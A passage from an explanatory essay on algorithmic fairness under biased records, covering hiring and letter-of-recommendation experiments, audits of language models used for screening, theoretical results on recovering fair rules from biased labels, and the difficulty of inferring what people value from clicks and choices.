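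This experiment shows that equally qualified beginners can end up with different résumés because employers treated them differently. Whether those résumés are inaccurate depends on whether the first job taught skills. If it didn't, a Black applicant's résumé understates their ability because it lacks that job, which is measurement bias. If it did, the résumé accurately records a difference in skill caused by life's bias. Bohren and colleagues call these the *informational* and *technological* sources of systemic discrimination. We can't distinguish them from callbacks alone, because an employer may value experience for either reason.

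#### Letters of recommendation

Their other experiment isolates the informational source. The researchers gave a language model identical résumés under male and female names and had it write letters of recommendation. They then asked 296 hiring managers in science and engineering to rate applications of three kinds:

- a male name with a letter written for a man;
- a female name with the same letter, changed only in name and pronouns;
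- a female name with a letter written for a woman.

Managers rated the first two kinds about equally, so there was little sign of direct discrimination. But the rated likelihood of hiring was 0.27 standard deviations lower, and the expected wage 0.43 lower, for letters written for women than for letters written for men but given a female name.

The résumés were the same, so the letters can't reflect any difference in the candidates' qualifications, and WYSIWYG is false for them. An ordinary audit would have missed the problem because it attaches the same letter to every name. Measuring the language wouldn't have revealed it easily either. When Bohren and colleagues controlled for how much the letters emphasised qualities such as ability and leadership, almost all of the gap remained.

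It is less clear how far the result applies to letters written by people. Earlier studies found similar differences in language in real letters, but those letters describe people with different careers, which could also explain the differences. The experiment avoids this problem by having a machine write the letters, but it does not measure what human referees do.

### Auditing a language model used for hiring

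Employers can also use language models to screen applications, and auditing a model is much cheaper than auditing companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent systems, that tested each for racial bias with 24,024 pairs of applications. The bias reversed direction between generations of models. Only one model favoured white-associated names, and models that favoured Black-associated names also tended to favour female names.

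Other evidence suggests that this may not hold generally. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Switching between rating applications separately and ranking them against each other had about as large an effect as changing the names. An employer auditing a model would therefore need to use the same instructions and format as for real applicants.

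Even if the model reliably preferred Black-associated names, that wouldn't show whether it was making a mistake. At the car-industry firms, Black beginners had a much lower callback rate than white beginners, so it was harder for them to gain the same line of experience. If callbacks partly reflect ability, Black applicants with that line may be more able on average than white applicants with the same line, and a small preference could correct for the difference. But the preference could also be too large, or favour people who never faced that obstacle. Testing this would require comparing the model's recommendations with how well people later did the job, which is impossible with fictitious applicants.

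For the same reason, a model that ignores names isn't necessarily free of bias. It would pass the audit and still give lower ratings to candidates with the letters written for women.

### Why experiments cannot reach the normative reading

Evidence can count against the factual reading of WAE, as the New York extrapolation does for recorded misconduct, but the normative reading applies even if the groups differ. Suppose some of the difference in missed court dates arises because more Black defendants have jobs that won't give them time off. Someone who thinks judges should disregard differences that arise this way can accept every estimate by Arnold and colleagues and still object to part of the gap they attribute to risk. Arnold and colleagues say that differences in risk may come from discrimination in policing, housing or employment, which their measure deliberately leaves out.

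Experiments can support one premise of the normative argument. The car-industry study traces a difference in experience to employers who treated equal beginners unequally, which is unjust under most theories of justice. But under formal equality of opportunity, a later employer isn't responsible for that difference. More applications would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but they wouldn't settle whether that view is right.

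The choice of reference qualification has the same limit. Bohren and colleagues point out that a researcher who holds only the record equal measures just direct discrimination, while one who holds nothing equal counts the whole gap between the groups as discrimination. Between these extremes, a researcher must first choose which earlier decisions to include; only then can the experiment produce a figure for systemic discrimination.

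## What it costs to act on the wrong assumption

A college that needs an admissions rule this year can't wait for an experiment to settle whether its records are accurate, but it can ask what will happen if its assumption about them is false. Researchers can seldom find this out from real records, because nobody has the true labels to compare them with, so they create the bias themselves. They take labels they treat as true, corrupt some in a known way, train a model on the corrupted labels, and score its predictions against the originals.

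### Accuracy against which labels?

Researchers often describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off, since a model that must satisfy a constraint has fewer ways to fit its data. But the size and even the direction of the trade-off depend on which labels they use to measure accuracy. Suppose two groups have 100 students each and half of each group truly succeeds, but the register lists only 30 of the 50 successes in group 1:

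| Model | Favourable predictions (groups 0 and 1) | Accuracy on the register | Accuracy on true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the register | 50 and 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Equal rates, adds the 20 missing students | 50 and 50 | 90% | 100% |
| Equal rates, adds 20 who failed | 50 and 50 | 90% | 80% |

Equal rates lower the model's score by 10 points when it is measured against the register. When it is measured against true success, they raise or lower the score by 10 points, depending on whom the model adds, but both versions score the same against the register. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers on fairness commonly acknowledge that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

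Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, made this comparison with simulated bias. In one set of data, they generated people whose true labels didn't depend on their group, which builds in WAE. In another, they declared the COMPAS reoffending labels to be true and removed cases until both groups had the same rate. They then made some labels depend on group membership and trained several models on the result. Some of these models paid a penalty for unequal rates:

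penalty = (average predicted chance in group 0 − average predicted chance in group 1)²

The fairer models were more accurate than an ordinary model when scored against the true labels, and their advantage grew as the label bias increased. They sometimes looked less accurate when scored against the corrupted labels.

This result depends on WAE, as Wick and colleagues acknowledge. When they kept all the COMPAS cases, the groups had different rates, so WAE was false. Forcing the rates together then lowered accuracy against the true labels until they had added a lot of label bias, and only then raised it.

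Suppose 60 of 100 people in group 0 and 40 of 100 in group 1 truly succeed, but the register omits some of group 1's successes. A model that reproduces the register makes one mistake for each omitted success. By Yeom and Tschantz's accuracy bound, a model that predicts success at the same rate for both groups makes at least 20 mistakes. It can do better than the first model only if the register omits more than half of group 1's successes.

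### When a constraint recovers the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can sometimes undo the bias completely. Their main result concerns *equal opportunity*, the half of equalized odds that requires equal false negative rates.

In Blum and Stangl's model, the records for group 0 are accurate, but those for group 1 can be wrong in two ways. *Under-representation* removes some people from the data, at a rate that depends on their outcome. *Labelling bias* records some successes as failures. Blum and Stangl also assume that the best possible rule favours the same share of each group and is wrong equally often for everyone. This means the groups have equal base rates, so WAE is true.

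For example, suppose each group has 100 promising applicants, of whom 80 would succeed, and 100 unpromising ones, of whom 20 would. The best rule admits the promising half of each group. Labelling bias then hides half of the successes in group 1:

| Group 1 | Recorded successes | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| Promising | 40 | 60 |
| Unpromising | 10 | 90 |

Most of the promising applicants in group 1 now appear to have failed, so a model trained only for accuracy rejects the whole group. Equal opportunity prevents this, because a model that rejected everyone in group 1 would also have to reject everyone in group 0, where it would make many more mistakes. The best rule still satisfies equal opportunity, because it admits 80% of the recorded successes in each group (40 of 50 in group 1 and 80 of 100 in group 0).

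| Rule | Mistakes according to the records | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the promising half of group 0 and nobody from group 1 | 90 | 140 |
| Admit the promising half of each group | 110 | 80 |
| Reject everyone | 150 | 200 |

The constraint adds 20 mistakes on paper and removes 60 real ones.

Recovery requires two conditions. Let r be group 1's share of the population, η the best rule's error rate, ν the share of group 1's successes that labelling bias hides, and β₊ and β₋ the shares of its successes and failures that remain in the data. Then

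(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The model rejects everyone if the first condition fails and accepts everyone if the second fails. If group 1 is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, both conditions hold for any amount of either bias short of hiding every success.

In the example, the first condition fails if group 1 makes up more than three-quarters of the applicants. The constrained model then rejects everybody, so the bias against group 1 also hurts group 0.

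Other interventions recover the best rule less often. Under labelling bias, the best rule violates equalized odds on the records. In the example, it admits 20% of the recorded failures in group 0 and 40% of those in group 1, because many of group 1's recorded failures are hidden successes. Blum and Stangl also consider giving group 1's recorded successes extra weight until the groups' success rates match. This corrects either bias alone but can fail when both are present. Suppose 100 people in group 1 would succeed and 300 would fail. If labelling bias hides half of the successes and two-thirds of the 300 are missing from the records, 50 recorded successes remain among 200 people. The success rate is still 25%, so the weights don't change and the bias remains.

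Blum and Stangl say demographic parity is inadequate under both kinds of bias. Their counterexample works for under-representation, but labelling bias alone doesn't change who the applicants are. In the example, the best rule admits half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity, and no other rule with equal admission rates makes fewer recorded mistakes.

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this model. They also extend the guarantee to cases where the best rule is more reliable for some people than for others. For more realistic populations, they prove a similar result when the target rule may leave uncertain cases undecided.

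They also find that recovery can fail when the same bias acts repeatedly. In the example, a second round of labelling bias would leave only a quarter of group 1's successes on record. Rejecting everyone would then tie with the best rule at 125 recorded mistakes, and after a third round it would have fewer recorded mistakes than the best rule.

The most fragile assumption is that the bias affects group 1's successes at random. Suppose the 50 hidden successes all came from promising applicants, perhaps because assessors resented the strongest candidates. Only 30 of the 50 recorded successes would then come from promising applicants, or 60%, compared with 80% in group 0. The best rule would fail equal opportunity, so imposing that constraint would push the model away from the best rule.

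### When people are missing from the data

The Dutch tax administration used a system to choose which childcare benefit recipients to check for fraud, and thousands of parents faced false accusations. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system's data relied heavily on tips from the public. It suggests that people may have reported fraud by foreigners more readily than fraud by Dutch citizens. If so, the data would contain too many fraudulent foreigners and too few fraudulent Dutch citizens, even if every tip were correct. This is *selection bias*, which includes under-representation.

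Favier and colleagues analyse label bias and selection bias in a world where groups have equal base rates. (They call this assumption statistical parity, and use "We're All Equal" for the claim that group makes no difference between people with the same features.) Label bias leaves the mix of people in the data unchanged, so a model that gives groups equal rates of positive predictions in the true population also does so in the biased data. Selection bias changes the mix, so the same model can have unequal rates in the biased data, and forcing them to be equal overcorrects.

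Now suppose that, for the same applicants, the records of half of group 1's successes are missing from the file. The file now contains 60 promising people from that group, of whom 40 succeeded, and 90 unpromising ones. An ordinary model still learns to admit only the promising people, but they make up 40% of group 1 in the file, compared with 50% of group 0. The most accurate rule that admits both groups in the file at equal rates therefore also admits 15 of the 90 unpromising people. If the college uses this rule on 200 new applicants from group 1, half of them promising, it will admit about 117, or 58%, compared with 50% of group 0.

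WAE is true throughout this example, but the college would still have done better with no constraint. Choosing the right worldview isn't enough if the college is wrong about how the bias entered the data.

Wick and colleagues had observed this overshoot in their simulations. Under selection bias, the ordinary model was unfair to the protected group, while two methods that equalised rates in the training data became unfair to the other group. A third method applied the penalty to a separate, unlabelled sample representative of the whole population, and its rates stayed nearly equal. A college could do the same by checking rates among all its applicants instead of only the students in its register.

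That method needs a representative set of people. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, called this a critical limitation and said it wasn't obvious how to gather such data (NeurIPS, 2019). The reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but found its technical contribution and experiments weak, according to NeurIPS.

Favier and colleagues ran simulations with known bias. A method that equalises rates during training performed best under label bias but overshot under selection bias. A reweighting method did worse than expected on one form of selection bias, even though its formula exactly reverses that bias, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

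Their analysis also includes cases where the data can refute a combination of assumptions. In one invented dataset, every man with a doctorate has a favourable label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has an unfavourable one. Random label changes would have left exceptions to this pattern, so the men's recorded rate of 71% must be right. The women's recorded rate is 27%, but two-thirds of women with doctorates have favourable labels. If the bias hides the same share of women's successes at every level of education, it hides at most a third of them, so the women's true rate is at most 41%. The two groups therefore can't have equal true rates if random label bias is the only problem.

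Someone who believes in WAE could reply that the bias was worse for women with doctorates, and no one could disprove that using the labels. The test also needs accurate estimates for each kind of person, which are hard to get from real data.

### Stating how the records went wrong

In *ProbLog4Fairness*, the user describes the suspected bias in a short program and doesn't have to assume that groups are equal. Adriaensen and colleagues tested it on artificial data based on *Bias on Demand*, a 2023 framework by Baumann and four colleagues for generating data with chosen kinds of bias. Such generators let researchers study each kind of bias separately, which is one of the aims of Baumann's dissertation.

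The tests covered biased labels, biased features, and historical bias, in which unfair circumstances have changed both the features and the outcomes. When the program contained the correct bias rates, the model was about as accurate and fair as one trained on unbiased data. Adriaensen and colleagues then repeated the label-bias test with groups that really differed. Their method kept the real gap and removed the part caused by biased labels, while the competing methods wrongly pushed the whole gap to zero.

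In another test, the true rate of label bias was 30%, and the researchers varied the rate set in the program. The model was most accurate when the two rates matched, but small errors made little difference. A college that roughly estimated the rate by tracing a sample of students who left might therefore do better than one that assumed 0% or the rate that would make the groups equal.

Adriaensen and colleagues also used a dataset of 856 students with two sets of labels: whether each student passed an exam, and predictions by people whom earlier researchers had primed to be biased against male students. After training on the biased predictions, the model matched the real results better than the competing fairness methods did. The competing methods appeared better when scored against the biased predictions. Adriaensen and colleagues could estimate the bias because they had both sets of labels,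 which a university would seldom have for all its students.

The 2022 study of academic performance prediction recommends equalized odds, partly on the grounds that WYSIWYG is an appropriate assumption for predicting grades. If markers have wrongly failed some students in one group, equalized odds could rule out a perfect predictor of who deserved to pass.

Equal opportunity is safer in this respect. As long as nobody passed who deserved to fail, a perfect predictor of who deserved to pass will favour every student with a recorded pass in both groups, so it meets the criterion even if the markers were biased. However, equal opportunity does not limit false positives, so if the marks are accurate, it protects students less than equalized odds would.

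### Choosing without knowing

A college that can't tell which worldview is true can compare the harm from each mistake. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and, judging by their records, 60 in group 0 and 40 in group 1 would succeed. If "We're All Equal" (WAE) is true, 60 would succeed in each group. The college can follow the records, or it can admit 20 more people from group 1 so that 60 are admitted from each group.

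Let w be the probability that WAE is true and g the share of those 20 people who would succeed if it is. Let R be the harm of rejecting someone who would succeed, and A the harm of admitting someone who would fail. If WYSIWYG is the only alternative, equal rates do less harm on average when

w × g > A / (A + R)

If a wrong rejection is three times as bad as a wrong admission, the right-hand side is 25%. A college that can identify the right 20 people should then equalise rates if it gives WAE a probability above 25%. If only half of the people it adds would succeed, the probability must be above 50%. Lenders may reach a different answer from colleges, because a loan that someone can't repay can do the borrower lasting harm.

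Because of the selective labels problem, the college can find wrong admissions more easily than wrong rejections. It could therefore admit some of the additional applicants at random and follow their progress, as long as it measures success with something better than the records it doubts.

If places are limited, the additional admissions also displace people from group 0. With 100 places, the college would go from admitting 60 and 40 to admitting 50 from each group. If the records are accurate, 10 people in group 0 who would have succeeded lose their places to 10 in group 1 who will fail. Without a limit on places, the mistakes mostly affect group 1, whichever worldview is true:

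| Policy | If the records are accurate (WYSIWYG) | If the groups are equal (WAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the records (admit 60 and 40) | No mistakes | 20 people in group 1 who would succeed are rejected |
| Equalise rates (admit 60 and 60) | 20 people in group 1 are admitted and fail, and the college bears the cost of teaching them | No mistakes if the college adds the right 20 people; otherwise, some in group 1 who would succeed are still rejected and others are admitted and fail |

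## The same problem in learning what people value from what they do

A college may also want to know what its students value, for example to decide which courses to recommend. If students from one group rarely click on postgraduate courses, software trained on clicks will learn to show them something else. These students may have no interest in further study, or they may want it but know they can't afford it.

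In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) find this problem in many algorithms that learn from behaviour. Designers train a recommender to predict clicks but hope it will identify what users prefer. They train a medical algorithm to predict the diagnosis a radiologist makes in the moment, but hope for the one the radiologist would make on reflection.

The fairness framework fits this problem as follows:

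| | College admissions | Learning preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Ability | What people value |
| Observed data | Test scores | Choices, clicks and replies |
| Output | Predicted success | A learned reward, which the system then tries to increase |

No published work seems to set out this comparison in full, so it is pieced together here from two literatures. Gabriel (2020) comes close in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warning that an AI system guided by people's preferences could act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

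### Choices as noisy evidence

*Inverse reinforcement learning* methods use people's behavior to estimate a *reward function*, which scores how good each action is in each situation by the person's own standards. Recommenders that learn from clicks rely on a similar idea. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) describe the assumption behind both as "what people choose is what they want", which is WYSIWYG applied to values.

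Many of these methods allow for mistakes by using the *logit choice rule*. When someone chooses between further study and a job, the rule is

Pr[chooses study] = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

where v is how much more the person values study than the job. Someone with a v of zero picks each option half the time, and the larger v is, the more often they pick study. If p is the share of occasions on which they pick study, then

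v = ln(p / (1 − p))

This rule allows only for random mistakes, though it looks more cautious than WYSIWYG. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) warn in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that repeated mistakes distort the inference. Suppose someone watches one more video on 90 evenings out of 100 and regrets it every time. The rule gives a v of ln 9, or about 2.2, in favour of the extra video, so it treats a bad habit as a strong preference. It can correct for occasional slips, as a college can correct for a registrar who loses records at random.

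### Less interest or a higher cost?

In a made-up example, 80% of the students in group 0 choose further study and 50% of those in group 1 do. The rule gives group 0 a v of ln 4, or about 1.39, and group 1 a v of zero. Group 1 may simply value study less. But its students may value it just as much and face a cost of 1.39 that nobody has recorded, such as a sick parent at home or a hostile department. If c is this cost, the choices reveal only the difference between value and cost:

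v − c = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that group 0 faces no such cost. At least three accounts of group 1 then fit the same choices:

| Account | Value of study to group 1 | Unrecorded cost | Share choosing study if the cost disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices are accurate (WYSIWYG) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Both groups value study equally (WAE) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 80% |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 | 67% |

As with true and recorded offending, more data of the same kind would not separate the two unknowns.

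Costs the college has recorded are easier to account for. If group 1 pays higher fees, the college can include the fees in its model. It still has to estimate how much utility a given sum represents, and £1,000 usually matters more to a poor student than to a rich one.

To test the last column of the table, the college could remove the cost for a random sample of group 1 and count how many then choose study. If 80% did, that would support WAE. A result of 50% would be harder to interpret, because the college might have paid the fees of students whose real obstacle was the sick parent.

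Group 1's choices could also be noisier. Many versions of the rule multiply v by a number β, which measures how reliably people pick what they prefer:

Pr[chooses study] = 1 / (1 + e^(−βv))

If the application form confuses students in group 1 so badly that they tick a box at random, their β is zero and half of them choose study, however much they value it. A grant would make no difference, but a clearer form would. A cost always makes study look less attractive, whereas noise moves the share of each group choosing an option towards 50%. Noise can therefore make a group that dislikes an option seem to like it more than it does.

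### Why simplicity does not settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, doesn't help here. They describe a person as a reward function together with a *planner*, the process, including any biases, that turns the person's wants into behaviour. The logit rule is one possible planner. They also assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

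Even then, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Suppose a student always turns down further study. Three odd accounts fit perfectly:

| What the student wants | How the student chooses |
|---|---|
| To turn down study, for its own sake | Always picks the best option |
| To study | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Turns down study whatever the rewards are |

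Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each odd account adds only a few instructions to that description, so it is almost as simple as any account that fits can be.

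A realistic account is probably longer because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the strength of this effect for each product and person. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any account short.

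Their point about opposites doesn't depend on a conjecture about human biases. If we take the most plausible account of a person, reverse everything they want, and reverse the planner so that it aims for the worst result, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few instructions. In the college example, we therefore can't use simplicity to rule out the possibility that group 0 values study at −1.39 and tends to choose what it likes less.

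A system that is wrong about what a person values could do serious harm. *Regret* is the difference between the best result a system could have achieved for someone and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Nobody seriously believes that students seek out what they hate. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people rule this out using shared *normative assumptions* about what others want and how sensibly they choose, which they could not have learned from behaviour alone. WYSIWYG and WAE can each serve as a normative assumption, since each picks out one row of the table of costs. A weaker assumption also helps. If the college is confident that group 1's cost is between 0 and 0.69, it can conclude that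 group 0 values study more than group 1 does, by between 0.69 and 1.39. Learning values with modest assumptions may therefore still be possible, even though the theorem rules out learning them with none.

### Asking people what they want

The obvious second way to measure what people value is to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 users of Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies and retweets. They then mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

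On average, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, and they rated its political choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm also selected angrier tweets and more tweets expressing hostility between political groups. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this algorithm, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

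*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models how this can happen when people want one thing in the moment and another on reflection. A platform that measures only engagement may keep increasing it until users suddenly quit. The same increase in engagement can leave users happier or less happy, depending on how the content changes.

Milli and colleagues also built a timeline for each user from the ten tweets that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the algorithm's timeline. But partisanship fell mainly because users wanted fewer tweets from the other political side. A designer who hoped that asking people would expose them to more opposing views would be disappointed. (The choice was limited to about 20 tweets per user, half of them already picked for engagement, so users might have welcomed more civil opponents if any had been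 available.)

#### Errors that differ by group

A gap between what people click on and what they say they want counts as measurement bias only if it differs by group. Agan and colleagues looked for such a difference in how people respond to posts from their own group and from others. They had 981 people choose films recommended by strangers, and randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested race and sex. Participants with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 3.1 points for those in a hurry.

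A second experiment with 753 white men found no significant preference in either condition. Even so, in both experiments an algorithm favoured the participants' own group more when trained on the hurried choices than when trained on the unhurried ones.

Agan and colleagues then asked 662 American Facebook users how much they wanted to see posts near the top of their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook ranked those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. In India, the difference between Hindus and Muslims was 1.11 places. The researchers detected no such difference in Facebook's friend suggestions, and users reported choosing friends more deliberately than they scroll through posts.

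This fits the theory that algorithms learn biases from hasty behaviour, but the two Facebook systems differ in other ways. The researchers also asked different questions about each system. For friend suggestions, they asked how familiar the person was, but a user may know someone well and not want them as a friend.

Agan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask a small sample of users what they want, learn where their behaviour differs from it, and correct the rankings for everyone. This works only to the extent that the users' answers accurately describe what they want.

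Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared two groups of users. They asked 715 Americans about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts on their feeds. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of values matched exactly, and −1 that they were opposites:

| Average correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
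|---|---|---|
| Values that the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In both parties, people followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Epstein and colleagues suggest the feed went wrong because people also reply to posts to argue with them, and Democrats saw more posts they disagreed with. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If this explanation is right, a reply is a worse proxy for Democrats' values than for Republicans', which makes this case the closest counterpart to measurement bias. But the engagement figures come from only 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

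### Wants that have adapted to circumstances

Asking people what they value doesn't help if they have stopped wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting wants *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster compared them to those of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum treats this as a reason to judge how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are.

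Adaptive preferences are the counterpart of life's bias, because circumstances have changed the people themselves and a record of their present wants can be accurate. In the last row of the earlier table, group 1 valued study at 0.69 and faced a cost of 0.69. Adaptation could explain the rest of the gap:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 | Source of the new gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of study if it had always been within reach | 1.39 | 1.39 | None |
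| Value of study now | 1.39 | 0.69 | Adaptation |
| Value inferred from choices | 1.39 | 0 | Unrecorded cost |

A survey answered honestly would find the figures in the middle row. Removing the cost would raise group 1's share from 50% to 67%, but no experiment on today's students can measure the figures in the top row, because they describe lives the students haven't led. Those figures also depend on which other life one imagines, as potential at birth does.

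Gabriel considers two targets that would rely less on present wants. An AI system could follow *informed preferences*, which are what people would want if they were rational and well informed. This would help a student who has given up on studying because she wrongly believes that people like her never get grants, but it would do less for one who knows all the facts and no longer wants to study. A system could also promote people's *interests*, such as health, education and autonomy, whether or not people want these things. Its designers would then need a theory of what is good for people, and Gabriel points out that having an interest in something doesn't always entitle a person to it.

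Systems that learn preferences can also change them. *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which switching on X's algorithmic feed moved users' political views to the right and switching it off did not move them back. The effect may not be general. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram that found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps after up to three months.

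Where such effects exist, user satisfaction is weak evidence that a system is working well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences whether it respects their agency or shapes what they want. If a recommender hides postgraduate courses from students in group 1 because it predicts they won't be interested, they may lose interest, which would make the prediction correct.

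### Where the comparison breaks down

People have a special authority over their own values that they don't have over the oxygen in their blood. A doctor who trusts a laboratory result over a patient's own impression does the patient no wrong. But when a student says that she doesn't want a master's degree, her answer is usually the best evidence of what she values, and it is a decision that others should normally respect, even if they think she is mistaken. A stated preference is therefore more than another proxy, although people can still misjudge or misreport what they want. Agan and colleagues accept that nobody can know for certain what someone's true preferences are.

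The assumption that groups are equal is also less plausible for wants than for abilities. One argument for WAE was that people aren't sorted into groups by traits such as grit. This argument is weaker for values, because people often join religious and political groups because of what they value. It would be absurd to assume that Democrats and Republicans have the same values. Even when people are born into a group, its traditions may lead them to want different lives from people outside it. This need not be a disadvantage. Someone who would rather be a carpenter than a mathematician is no worse off for that preference, whereas someone who is worse at mathematics will do worse on a mathematics course.

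WAE is more reasonable for basic needs. Gabriel thinks people disagree relatively little about the core elements of well-being, such as health, shelter and education. A system could assume that two groups have an equal interest in being healthy without assuming they want the same careers.

Correcting an estimate of what people want also risks paternalism. When a college adds points to an applicant's test score, the applicant can still refuse the place it offers. But if software adds 1.39 to the value that group 1 seems to put on study, and then hides job advertisements from students or fills in applications for them, it makes part of the choice for them. If the students really are less keen on study, raising their enrolment from 50% to 80% would steer 30 in every 100 into courses they would have turned down.

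The college could instead offer grants and show the courses to everyone. If cost was the obstacle, more students from group 1 will enrol, and if they weren't interested, they can ignore the offer. This is safer when the college doesn't know what students value, because it doesn't have to guess correctly for each one. The college still has to judge which costs to remove and which courses to put at the top of the page.
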